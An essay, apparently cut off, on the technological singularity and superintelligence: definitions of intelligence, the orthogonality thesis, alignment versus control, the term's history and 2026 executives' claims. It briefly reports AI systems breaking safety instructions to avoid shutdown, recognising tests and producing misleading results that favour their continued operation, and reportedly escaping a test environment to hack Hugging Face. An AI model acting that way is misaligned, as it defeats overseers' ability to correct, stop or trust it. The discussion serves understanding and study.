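# The technological singularity and the idea of a superintelligence that humans cannot understand or control

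## The terms the argument needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that people's earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. Writers on the subject usually expect machines smarter than people to bring it about. A machine that greatly exceeded the best human performance in virtually every intellectual field would be an artificial superintelligence, and nobody has built one. The worry that people could neither understand nor control such a machine rests on a chain of five claims:

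1. Machines can pass the human level of intelligence.
2. Improvement then feeds on itself, because machines that are good at AI research help to build better machines.
3. The result is far beyond human ability, and not just a little ahead of it.
4. People could not understand it.
5. People could not control it.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject a related one. Someone may be sure that machines will overtake people in every field and still expect slow progress afterwards, because experiments take time and chip factories take years to build. Someone else may doubt that improvement will feed on itself but still expect a superintelligence after decades of ordinary engineering. Understanding something is also different from being able to control it. Most drivers can steer a car but could not explain its gearbox, while a meteorologist understands a hurricane in some detail but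 cannot stop it.

Loss of control does not require a superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, includes a "passive" form in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they gradually lose control. That could happen with machines no more intelligent than their users. The full scenario, however, requires all five links to hold. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance.

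### Intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some 70 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In a longer paper from the same year, *Universal Intelligence*, they looked for common ground among the definitions that psychologists had offered. Nearly all of these describe an individual dealing with an outside environment, and most involve success at a goal, whatever the goal is. Many also stress learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features and wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

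An environment in this sense can be a chess game, a chemistry laboratory or a stock market. The word "wide" matters because a program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else has very little intelligence by this standard. An IQ score would be unsuitable for comparing machines, since it only ranks a person against other people, and one machine might outperform another by many orders of magnitude.

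Legg and Hutter also turned their sentence into a formula, which gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over the environments μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count most. An environment that needs ten more bits than another carries about a thousandth of the weight. No program can compute K in general, so the formula works as a definition but not as a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits) on which the weights depend. The argument about superintelligence needs only the verbal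 definition, not the weights.

That definition leaves out consciousness on purpose. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer might likewise seem intelligent and understand nothing. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters for their purposes only if it measurably affects performance. They treat consciousness and emotion the same way, without denying that such things exist. They also accept the odd consequence that a gigantic look-up table, with a stored answer for every situation, would count as highly intelligent. Leaving out consciousness seems right for a debate about what machines might do to the world, since a system that plans better than everyone has the same effects whether or not it feels anything.

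High intelligence does not guarantee good intentions either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that maximises the number of paperclips. Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine need not work out what is right and do it, even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them. The machine could be very good at prediction and planning but lack whatever ability is needed to grasp those facts.

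Bostrom concedes that a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Neither version settles which goals a machine will have when a company trains it on a vast amount of human writing.

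### How developers make AI systems

Traditional software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units that loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. To train a language model, developers give the network a piece of text, have it predict the next word and compare the prediction with the actual word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make similar predictions slightly more accurate. Repeating this process over an immense number of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

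Developers then adjust the weights further by rewarding good outputs. Sometimes people rate the outputs. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is correct and issue the reward itself.

The developers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the rewards, and the adjustments made during training produce everything else. Nobody writes a rule for irony or decides which unit should handle French grammar. The developers can therefore print every weight in the finished system and still not know what the weights do together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

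Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network is computing from its internal activity. This is difficult partly because a single unit in the network usually does not stand for any one concept. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares the units to letters of the alphabet, which, apart from exceptions such as "I", carry meaning only in combination. Researchers can identify some of the meaningful combinations, but in late 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team still stated on the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its work, that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

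### Agents and general intelligence

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools it has. Developers build one by connecting a trained model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's controls, and running it in a loop. The model selects a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for use in selecting the next step. An agent asked to arrange a trip, for example, may buy the tickets before the user has seen the itinerary. This matters for control because an agent's mistake may take effect before a person can review it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

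In December 2026 the strongest AI systems converse fluently, write working software and reason about science at an expert level, and they have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Working as agents, alone or in teams, they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less reliable at handling physical objects, getting facts right and completing long projects without going wrong.

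Whether such systems amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition. The term usually means a machine with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Legg coined it in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that someone else had already used it, according to the history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Researchers still disagree about how to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division, and the writer Michael Bhaskar set a much higher standard, an AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Their definition, one of several in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), comes close to describing a superintelligence. A machine could easily meet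 the lower standard and fail the higher one, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless the forecaster defines it.

There may also be no single day on which machines reach the human level. *A Definition of AGI* scores intelligence in ten areas, taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 per cent overall, against 27 per cent for its predecessor GPT-4. Models of that period did well on knowledge and badly on storing long-term memories. Because of this unevenness, a machine may be far ahead of every human at its strongest skill by the time it matches an ordinary adult at its weakest.

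### Alignment and control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want, or ought to want. Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop the system, whatever it is trying to do. A prison governor has a good deal of control over inmates, even if the governor dislikes their aims. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon and depends on the surgeon meaning well.

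In principle, either alignment or control could keep people safe. An aligned machine might do no harm even if nobody could stop it, and a badly aligned one might do little harm as long as people could reliably switch it off. The dangerous case is a powerful system with neither. If Bostrom is right that intelligence and goals vary independently, greater intelligence will not produce alignment by itself, so people have to work on alignment separately. They also have to decide whose wishes count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for several answers, including the developer, the user, a particular community and society as a whole, whose wishes can conflict.

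In July 2026 the United Nations panel wrote that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating their instructions is accumulating. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken safety instructions in ways that avoided a shutdown. These results show that the behaviour can occur, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

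### Finding an answer and checking it

Verification means checking an answer, and for many problems it is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to give 1,022,117 can mean trying well over a hundred prime numbers by hand, but checking the answer, 1,009 and 1,013, takes one multiplication. The person who checks doesn't need to know how the answer was found. Mathematicians have programs that check a suitably written proof line by line, so they can establish that a theorem is true before anyone properly understands why. Verification therefore gives people a way to use the work of a machine that is better than they are at finding answers.

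Some answers are harder to check. If a machine recommended an economic policy whose effects take thirty years to appear, no quick calculation would show whether the advice was good. Checking the machine itself is harder still. The United Nations panel warns that leading systems are becoming better at recognising when they are being tested, and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not show how such a system behaves the rest of the time.

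## What "technological singularity" means

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula stops giving usable answers. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* gives the standard example, a graph that veers off towards infinity. Writers have applied the word to human history since the 1950s, but they disagree about what would happen at that point. Some mean very fast change and others mean the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, and the first could happen without the second. The difference now has some practical importance because several heads of technology companies announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close.

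### Faster change or smarter minds

Accounts of the term usually start with a sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing and game theory. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of life kept changing faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

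Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines or superhuman minds, or make clear whether he or von Neumann used the word. He was writing from memory, and he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste (Ulam, 1957). Ulam and von Neumann would both have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. The function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, has one at zero. In any region around zero, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The term therefore suggests wild unpredictability more than endless growth, though Ulam may have used it loosely.

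Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made greater-than-human intelligence part of the definition. In a January 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking only of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" and wrote that without it, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

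If human engineers cured most diseases and made energy almost free within ten years, Ulam's sentence might cover that decade, but Vinge's definition would not, because it requires superhuman minds. Vinge thought such minds might come from artificial intelligence, from computer networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the brain. He expected the links between people and computers to be an easier route than pure AI.

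Vinge thought the future would become impossible to predict partly because of his experience as a science fiction writer. Writers in the genre who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now the unknowable part seemed to begin soon. In a 1995 interview with Wired, archived by Elon University, he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point".

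Vinge did not stick to this very strictly. His 1993 essay contains several guesses about the world after the singularity, including human extinction and a world in which machines of roughly human ability do humble jobs inside larger systems. Later in the essay, he also gives the singularity a second "essence", an "intellectual runaway", although smarter minds could arrive without one.

Vinge's forecast was bolder than most because it gave dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. The window has four years left. The essay's abstract sets an earlier deadline, predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman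 intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody had built such an intelligence by then, although "the means" is vague enough that people can dispute whether the prediction failed.

Vinge also described what he would expect if he was wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing in them would ever "wake up". They would probably remember the period as a golden age, but progress would end. Progress has clearly not ended, but this doesn't show that the singularity is coming, since progress could continue for a long time without producing a superhuman mind.

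### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence exceeds the collective intelligence of humanity. People would also escape the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with computers.

Kurzweil reaches this conclusion by extending trends. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. According to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, he traces the same exponential growth back through vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical computers. He then projects it forward to the point where all computers combined have more computing power than all human brains. The forum LessWrong lists gene sequencing, internet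 speed and the resolution of brain scans as other examples of such growth. Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will occur in 2045.

An exponential curve, however, has no special point. Something that doubles every two years grows 32-fold every decade. Any stretch of the curve looks like any other of the same length once you rescale the vertical axis, so people at every date see a flat past and a steep climb ahead. The year 2045 comes from a threshold Kurzweil chose, not from the shape of the curve.

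Kurzweil's defenders can reply that a threshold may matter even on a smooth curve, just as water that warms steadily still boils at 100 degrees. The date is also less sensitive than it looks to his estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing power as he assumed, a two-year doubling time would delay the crossing by less than seven years. But his defenders still need to explain why matching human brains in computing power would be such a threshold. The obvious explanation is that smarter machines would start to do the inventing, which makes Kurzweil's argument depend on something much like Vinge's.

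A true mathematical singularity requires growth faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years. The formula 1/(T − t) grows this way and becomes infinite when the time t reaches T. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to the history of the world's population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people. Birth rates had fallen long before. Taken literally, a curve that heads for infinity implies only that the trend must break before the date, not whether the break will be an explosion or a slowdown.

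Another of Kurzweil's charts plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and shows the gaps between them shrinking. Critics objected that he had picked the milestones to suit himself. People also remember recent events in finer detail, so a list may give the telephone, the computer and the web an entry each but cover thousands of generations of toolmaking in one. A list like that would show acceleration whatever century it was written in. Kurzweil responded by combining more than a dozen lists from other sources, and found much the same pattern. Using other people's lists answers the first objection, but it does not remove a bias toward recent events that all the list-makers share.

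### The black hole

The other borrowed image is the black hole, from physics. The Long Now Foundation distinguishes two parts of a black hole that people often confuse. The event horizon is the boundary that not even light can cross from the inside. The singularity is the anomaly at the centre, where, as the physicist Stephen Hawking put it, the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down. Vinge's 1983 comparison used the centre, but later writers have often preferred the horizon.

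As analogies, a black hole's centre and its horizon would imply different things about history. General relativity fails at the centre. It still works at the horizon, so physicists can calculate what would happen to a traveller inside, even though nobody outside could ever watch it. A traveller who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon, but could not come back. If the comparison held exactly, a society could pass the point of no return without noticing.

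The black hole analogy isn't exact, because people outside a black hole never get information from inside it, while people who live until 2040 will find out what 2040 is like. Fog on a road may be a better comparison for most of what Vinge describes. A driver sees less far as the fog thickens, but the limit of vision moves forward with the car.

### Three schools

The term's meanings had become so confused that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sorted them into three schools for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which also studies AI risk. He identified a modest core claim and a much stronger one in each school. The third school goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines.

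| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of the future. | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction. | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they would do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable. |
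| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to create still smarter ones. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process rapidly produces a superintelligence. |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong version of Vinge's view, nobody can predict anything about that period. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the research, which the strong version of the intelligence explosion rules out. These two strong views also conflict with each other, because anyone who holds that a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable cannot be confident that it will start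 improving itself.

The strong claim about unpredictability is probably overstated. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Knowing where Deep Blue will move requires playing as well as Deep Blue, but even a weak player can safely predict that it will beat another weak player.

Yudkowsky also credited Vinge with coining the word and treated the event horizon as its original meaning. But Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appeared 25 years before Vinge's column, so accelerating change has a better claim to be the original meaning. Yudkowsky's essay is stronger when it demands that a theory of the singularity have premises and conclusions. One old definition made the singularity the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Little follows from this definition, because every process that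 speeds up and later slows down has such a moment.

### Myth and politics

The philosopher John Gray sees Kurzweil's singularity as a modern version of the end-times myth, in which one great event interrupts history and delivers believers from death. The security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025) makes a similar complaint about the excitement over AGI in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. (Eschatology is the theology of the last things.) He is suspicious of this excitement partly because definitions of AGI vary so widely.

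Yudkowsky mocked this kind of criticism in 2007, calling it "Apocalyptism", a fourth meaning invented by people who had heard about the singularity third-hand and missed all the arguments. He has a point, because an astronomer who calculated that an asteroid would hit the Earth would also be announcing the end of the world, and people would check the claim by redoing the calculation. The religious parallel helps explain why people might believe in the singularity on thin evidence. It is a good reason to be stricter with Kurzweil's promises of transcendence, which resemble what believers have always hoped for, but it has little force against Good's argument about machine design.

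James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more political objection in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. He observes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. In his view, their predictions justify enormous investment and make their companies look like the only possible guardians of the public, while governments pay less attention to harm that AI is already doing. His examples include warehouse software that times workers' movements and the psychological damage that content moderators suffer.

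He is especially hostile to claims that AGI is inevitable, because people who accept them stop asking whether anyone should build it. He also notes that since the mid-twentieth century, experts have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That timeframe is short enough to attract money but too long for anyone to be held accountable if the prediction fails.

A company can profit from a true claim, so O'Sullivan's account of motives does not settle whether superintelligence is possible. It also does not explain where the idea came from, since Ulam was writing about a dead friend and Vinge was a mathematics professor who gave a date by which he could be proved wrong. O'Sullivan's history is questionable here, because he says von Neumann foresaw machines that improve their own design, which Ulam never reported. He concedes that the theorists of superintelligence clarified questions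 about control that later proved useful to policymakers.

The charge of distraction is harder to assess. O'Sullivan points to a United States executive order on AI whose strongest duties applied to the largest models, but he acknowledges that it also dealt with civil rights and labour. His division between present and hypothetical harms has also become less clear since he wrote. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Still, it is sensible to ask, as he does, who benefits when a company announces a singularity.

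### The announcements of 2026

Even the news reports use different definitions. Kahn defines the singularity as a turning point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. That is a low bar, because AI meets it as soon as it gives AI researchers any real help, whether or not runaway improvement follows.

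Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and said much the same in July. *奥特曼马斯克豪言*, an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, links the July statement to another person's list of recent events, which included the Hugging Face attack and AI results on two old mathematical conjectures. The mathematical results are some evidence of superhuman ability in one field, and the attack is evidence about whether people can control AI. Neither shows that a machine can outdo people generally. Musk does not appear to have defined "singularity" either time, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

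Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, did offer a definition, based on a large inflection they had seen in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies. Kahn quotes them as telling investors that the world "had entered the singularity" as of 1 January, though the wording in the letter from Stripe (2026) is a little different: "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* quotes their explanation but ridicules the letter for its "wooly notions".

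Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's service more than doubled, and that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of Stripe's competitors. Census data give more independent support, with a 20 per cent rise in one-person firms since 2025, though the number of larger firms being formed was roughly flat. All of this fits the core claim about accelerating change. It doesn't fit Kurzweil's strong claim, because a smooth exponential has no inflection, and it has nothing to do with superhuman minds. The announcement also suited Stripe. Primack and Lawler (2026) report in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* that the company believes staying private is the best structure for such a consequential moment.

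Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful about timing. At a Google conference in May he said that humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity", suggesting that it was still ahead. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in about four years, or sooner. In June he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would recognise the foothills in ten years. In an interview for Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, he explained that to him the word "means the era that we're in". By that definition the singularity is already here, and we can learn nothing about machines from his remark, although it sounds like a forecast of something close to Vinge's event.

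Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most substantial case that the singularity has begun in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. Introducing the text in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) writes that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. He cited Vinge for the idea that AI will speed up science until people struggle to keep pace. This already seems to be happening in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn notes that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs.

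Yet falling behind in mathematics is a long way from Vinge's wall. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *Anthropic联合创始人* (2026), reports that Clark also presented an internal Anthropic projection in which AI could raise American economic output by nearly 50 per cent by 2030, under certain conditions. He added that AI was still under human control, with only a few years left to build safeguards. Clark called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", but someone who can offer a conditional forecast of national output four years ahead is still outside it. (O'Sullivan might add that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.)

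Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that people were already past the event horizon, though this would be hard to know if crossing it feels like nothing. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and predicted that it would be "hugely positive". ABC News took him to mean that AI had become able to improve itself. But 新智元 also reported that he described progress as gradual, not explosive, which amounts to accelerating change at most.

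On 6 December, Altman again placed the singularity in the future, saying in a podcast interview that humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, with AI doing the research that produces better AI, would go well for people. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people could still understand the future and make good predictions about it. Of the five statements, this one comes closest to Vinge's meaning. If governments set such a limit and it worked, the singularity in Vinge's sense would never happen.

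## What counts as a superintelligence

Anyone who wants to limit how far AI exceeds human intelligence, as Altman does, needs a way to tell how far ahead it is. The best-known definitions of superintelligence all compare a machine with people, but they differ on which people it must outperform, at what, and by how much.

### One genius or all of humanity

In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the fact that designing machines is one of those activities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom loosened the requirement slightly and also described a much more powerful stage, which he called strong superintelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote all three descriptions in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*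 and criticise the view of intelligence behind them.

| Definition | Whom the machine must outdo | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Bostrom's strong superintelligence | Present-day humanity combined | General intellectual ability | Vastly |

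Good's requirement that a machine far surpass humans at "all" intellectual activities is very strict. Suppose a machine discovers drugs, wins lawsuits and plans military campaigns far better than anybody alive, but is hopeless at cryptic crosswords. It fails Good's test because solving crosswords is an intellectual activity. It could still pass Bostrom's, which seems more sensible, because its weakness at crosswords would do little to ease concern about its other abilities. But Bostrom's phrase "of interest" does not specify whose interest counts, so two people could examine the same machine and disagree about whether it qualifies. His definition from the 1990s was more specific. It required a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that was brilliant at physics but had poor social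 skills would not have qualified.

Outdoing humanity as a whole is far harder. No single engineer could design a modern airliner, which takes thousands of specialists several years. A machine might be better than each of those specialists at their own job and still, working alone, take longer than the manufacturer. But developers can copy a program, so the machine's owner might soon run ten thousand copies if they had enough chips. How much the copies achieved would then depend on how well they worked together.

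Humanity's combined ability also changes over time. A chemist with a good AI system can do more than a chemist without one, so as AI systems improve, they raise the level that a superintelligence would have to exceed.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can think thoughts that people could not, however much time they had.

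Speed is the easiest of these to picture. Vinge called it "weak superhumanity" and gave the example of a mind that thinks a million times faster than its owners. Such a mind would live through a subjective year in about 32 seconds. If an owner took five seconds to ask it a question, the mind would experience that as nearly two months. Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but two weeks would feel to it like about 38,000 years.

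A fast mind would gain much less in work that depends on the outside world. A chemical reaction that takes an hour would seem to it to last 114 years. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), posted on his blog, The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking, because the answer also requires experiments. A fast mind could plan those experiments very well, since it would have a century to think while each one-hour test ran.

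The collective form works best on problems that divide into parts. Ten thousand competent people can test drugs on patients far faster than one person can, but they may be no better than one person at a problem that someone has to understand as a whole. Bostrom required a collective superintelligence to outperform existing organisations as well as individuals. Without that condition, a large university might almost qualify already. He also thought that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

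Vinge used the term "strong superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses human minds in more than speed. He found it hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, so he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a millionfold speed-up, the thousand years would pass in less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably still not understand prime numbers. Vinge allowed that the dog might gain some human insight if someone cleverly rewired its mind first.

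The dog example is a good argument that speed cannot replace every other ability, but it is weaker evidence that anything could be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. People have language and can write down a chain of thought too long to hold in their heads, so they may already have crossed a threshold that dogs have not. Human insight also depends a lot on culture. A person who spent a thousand years alone, with no books or teachers, might not discover much mathematics either.

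Vinge expected strong superhumanity to involve more than greater intelligence. Such minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, and they could copy and merge parts of themselves, so a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem. This would make them very strange, but people might still be able to follow their thoughts.

Claims that people could never understand a superintelligence depend on the quality form. If a machine thinks as a person does but a million times faster, a person could follow each step of its reasoning. Its owners could record that reasoning and read it at their own pace. An hour of the machine's work would equal 114 years of a person's thinking, so they could read only a small part of the record. But they could understand any page once they had read the earlier pages it relied on, unless there were too many to read in a lifetime.

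Humans may be unable to keep up with a very fast machine or a very large team of ordinary minds. But only a quality superintelligence could write a page that would baffle a human reader with unlimited time and paper. Vinge complained in 1993 that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak, fast kind, and he thought that considering the strong kind would lead to better guesses about the world after the singularity.

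### Whether "smarter" is one scale

"A million times faster" has a clear meaning because speed has a unit, but intelligence has none, and Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks readers to imagine ranking eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Scientists have no measurement that would produce such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability, but it is poor at most things people do.

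Some machines move faster than any human, and others lift more or cut better, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly expects the same of AI because he thinks that improving one ability means giving up some of another, in minds as in machines. If he is right, AI will produce many new kinds of thinking, some quite alien, but none better than ours at everything.

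Kelly's claim about trade-offs is less convincing now than when he made it. Developers then usually built separate programs for translation, image recognition and games, but a single leading model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. Specialised programs still play better chess, so trade-offs exist, but they have not stopped one system from becoming good at many things.

Kelly also asks why human intelligence should not already be the maximum, since as far as anyone knows no physical quantity is infinite. But a superintelligence only has to exceed human intelligence, and a finite limit could still be far above the human level. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had already reached the limit.

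Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the objection. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who rejects the assumption that AI must progress in a single line from narrow programs to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes "savant" systems, which far surpass people in some areas but remain far below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add the term "strange intelligence" for a mind whose strengths and weaknesses do not follow human patterns. It may show superhuman insight and then, in the same field, make a mistake that hardly any human would make.

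One complaint is that the human level makes a poor benchmark. People moved it when machines mastered chess, which was once considered a pinnacle of human intellect. It also favours what humans happen to do well. Humans learn languages easily, but they have small working memories and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A test of general intelligence based on what dolphins do well could be one that every human would fail.

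Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper complaint is about measurement. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they see no non-arbitrary way to combine success at so many goals, in so many environments, into one number. A researcher could list the kinds of task, weight each one and give a system an intelligence score of 3.56. Another researcher could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different score. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments the most weight, but that is one choice among many. The same problem affects any graph of an intelligence explosion because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence cannot grow exponentially without a scale on which to measure it.

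A machine could be superintelligent, however abilities are weighted, if it was better than humans at everything that matters. Suppose there are only two abilities, each marked out of ten, and a human scores 5 for both. A machine that scores 9 and 2 beats the human by 5.5 to 5 on average if the abilities count equally, but its average drops to 4.1 if the second ability counts for 70 per cent, so its rank depends on the weights. A machine that scores 9 and 6 beats the human whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive.

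The same is true of any number of abilities. Good defines his machine as ahead in all of them, so his definition makes sense even if intelligence has hundreds of dimensions. Kelly can still predict that nobody will ever build such a machine, but that is a claim about engineering, and future machines could prove it wrong.

This reply puts a machine above people without saying how far above, so when Vinge imagines a servant with "1000 times your capabilities in every way", the number has no clear meaning. The reply also depends on which abilities are listed. People can do better than a machine at some narrow tasks, such as recognising their own school friends, so the list has to contain abilities that matter for some purpose. Someone worried about losing control would probably list planning, persuasion, programming, strategy and scientific research. A machine far ahead in all of those would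 be a superintelligence for that purpose even if it could not do simple physical tasks. A machine that was ahead only at breaking into computers would not qualify, though it could still do enormous damage.

### A chess engine, a theorem prover and a team

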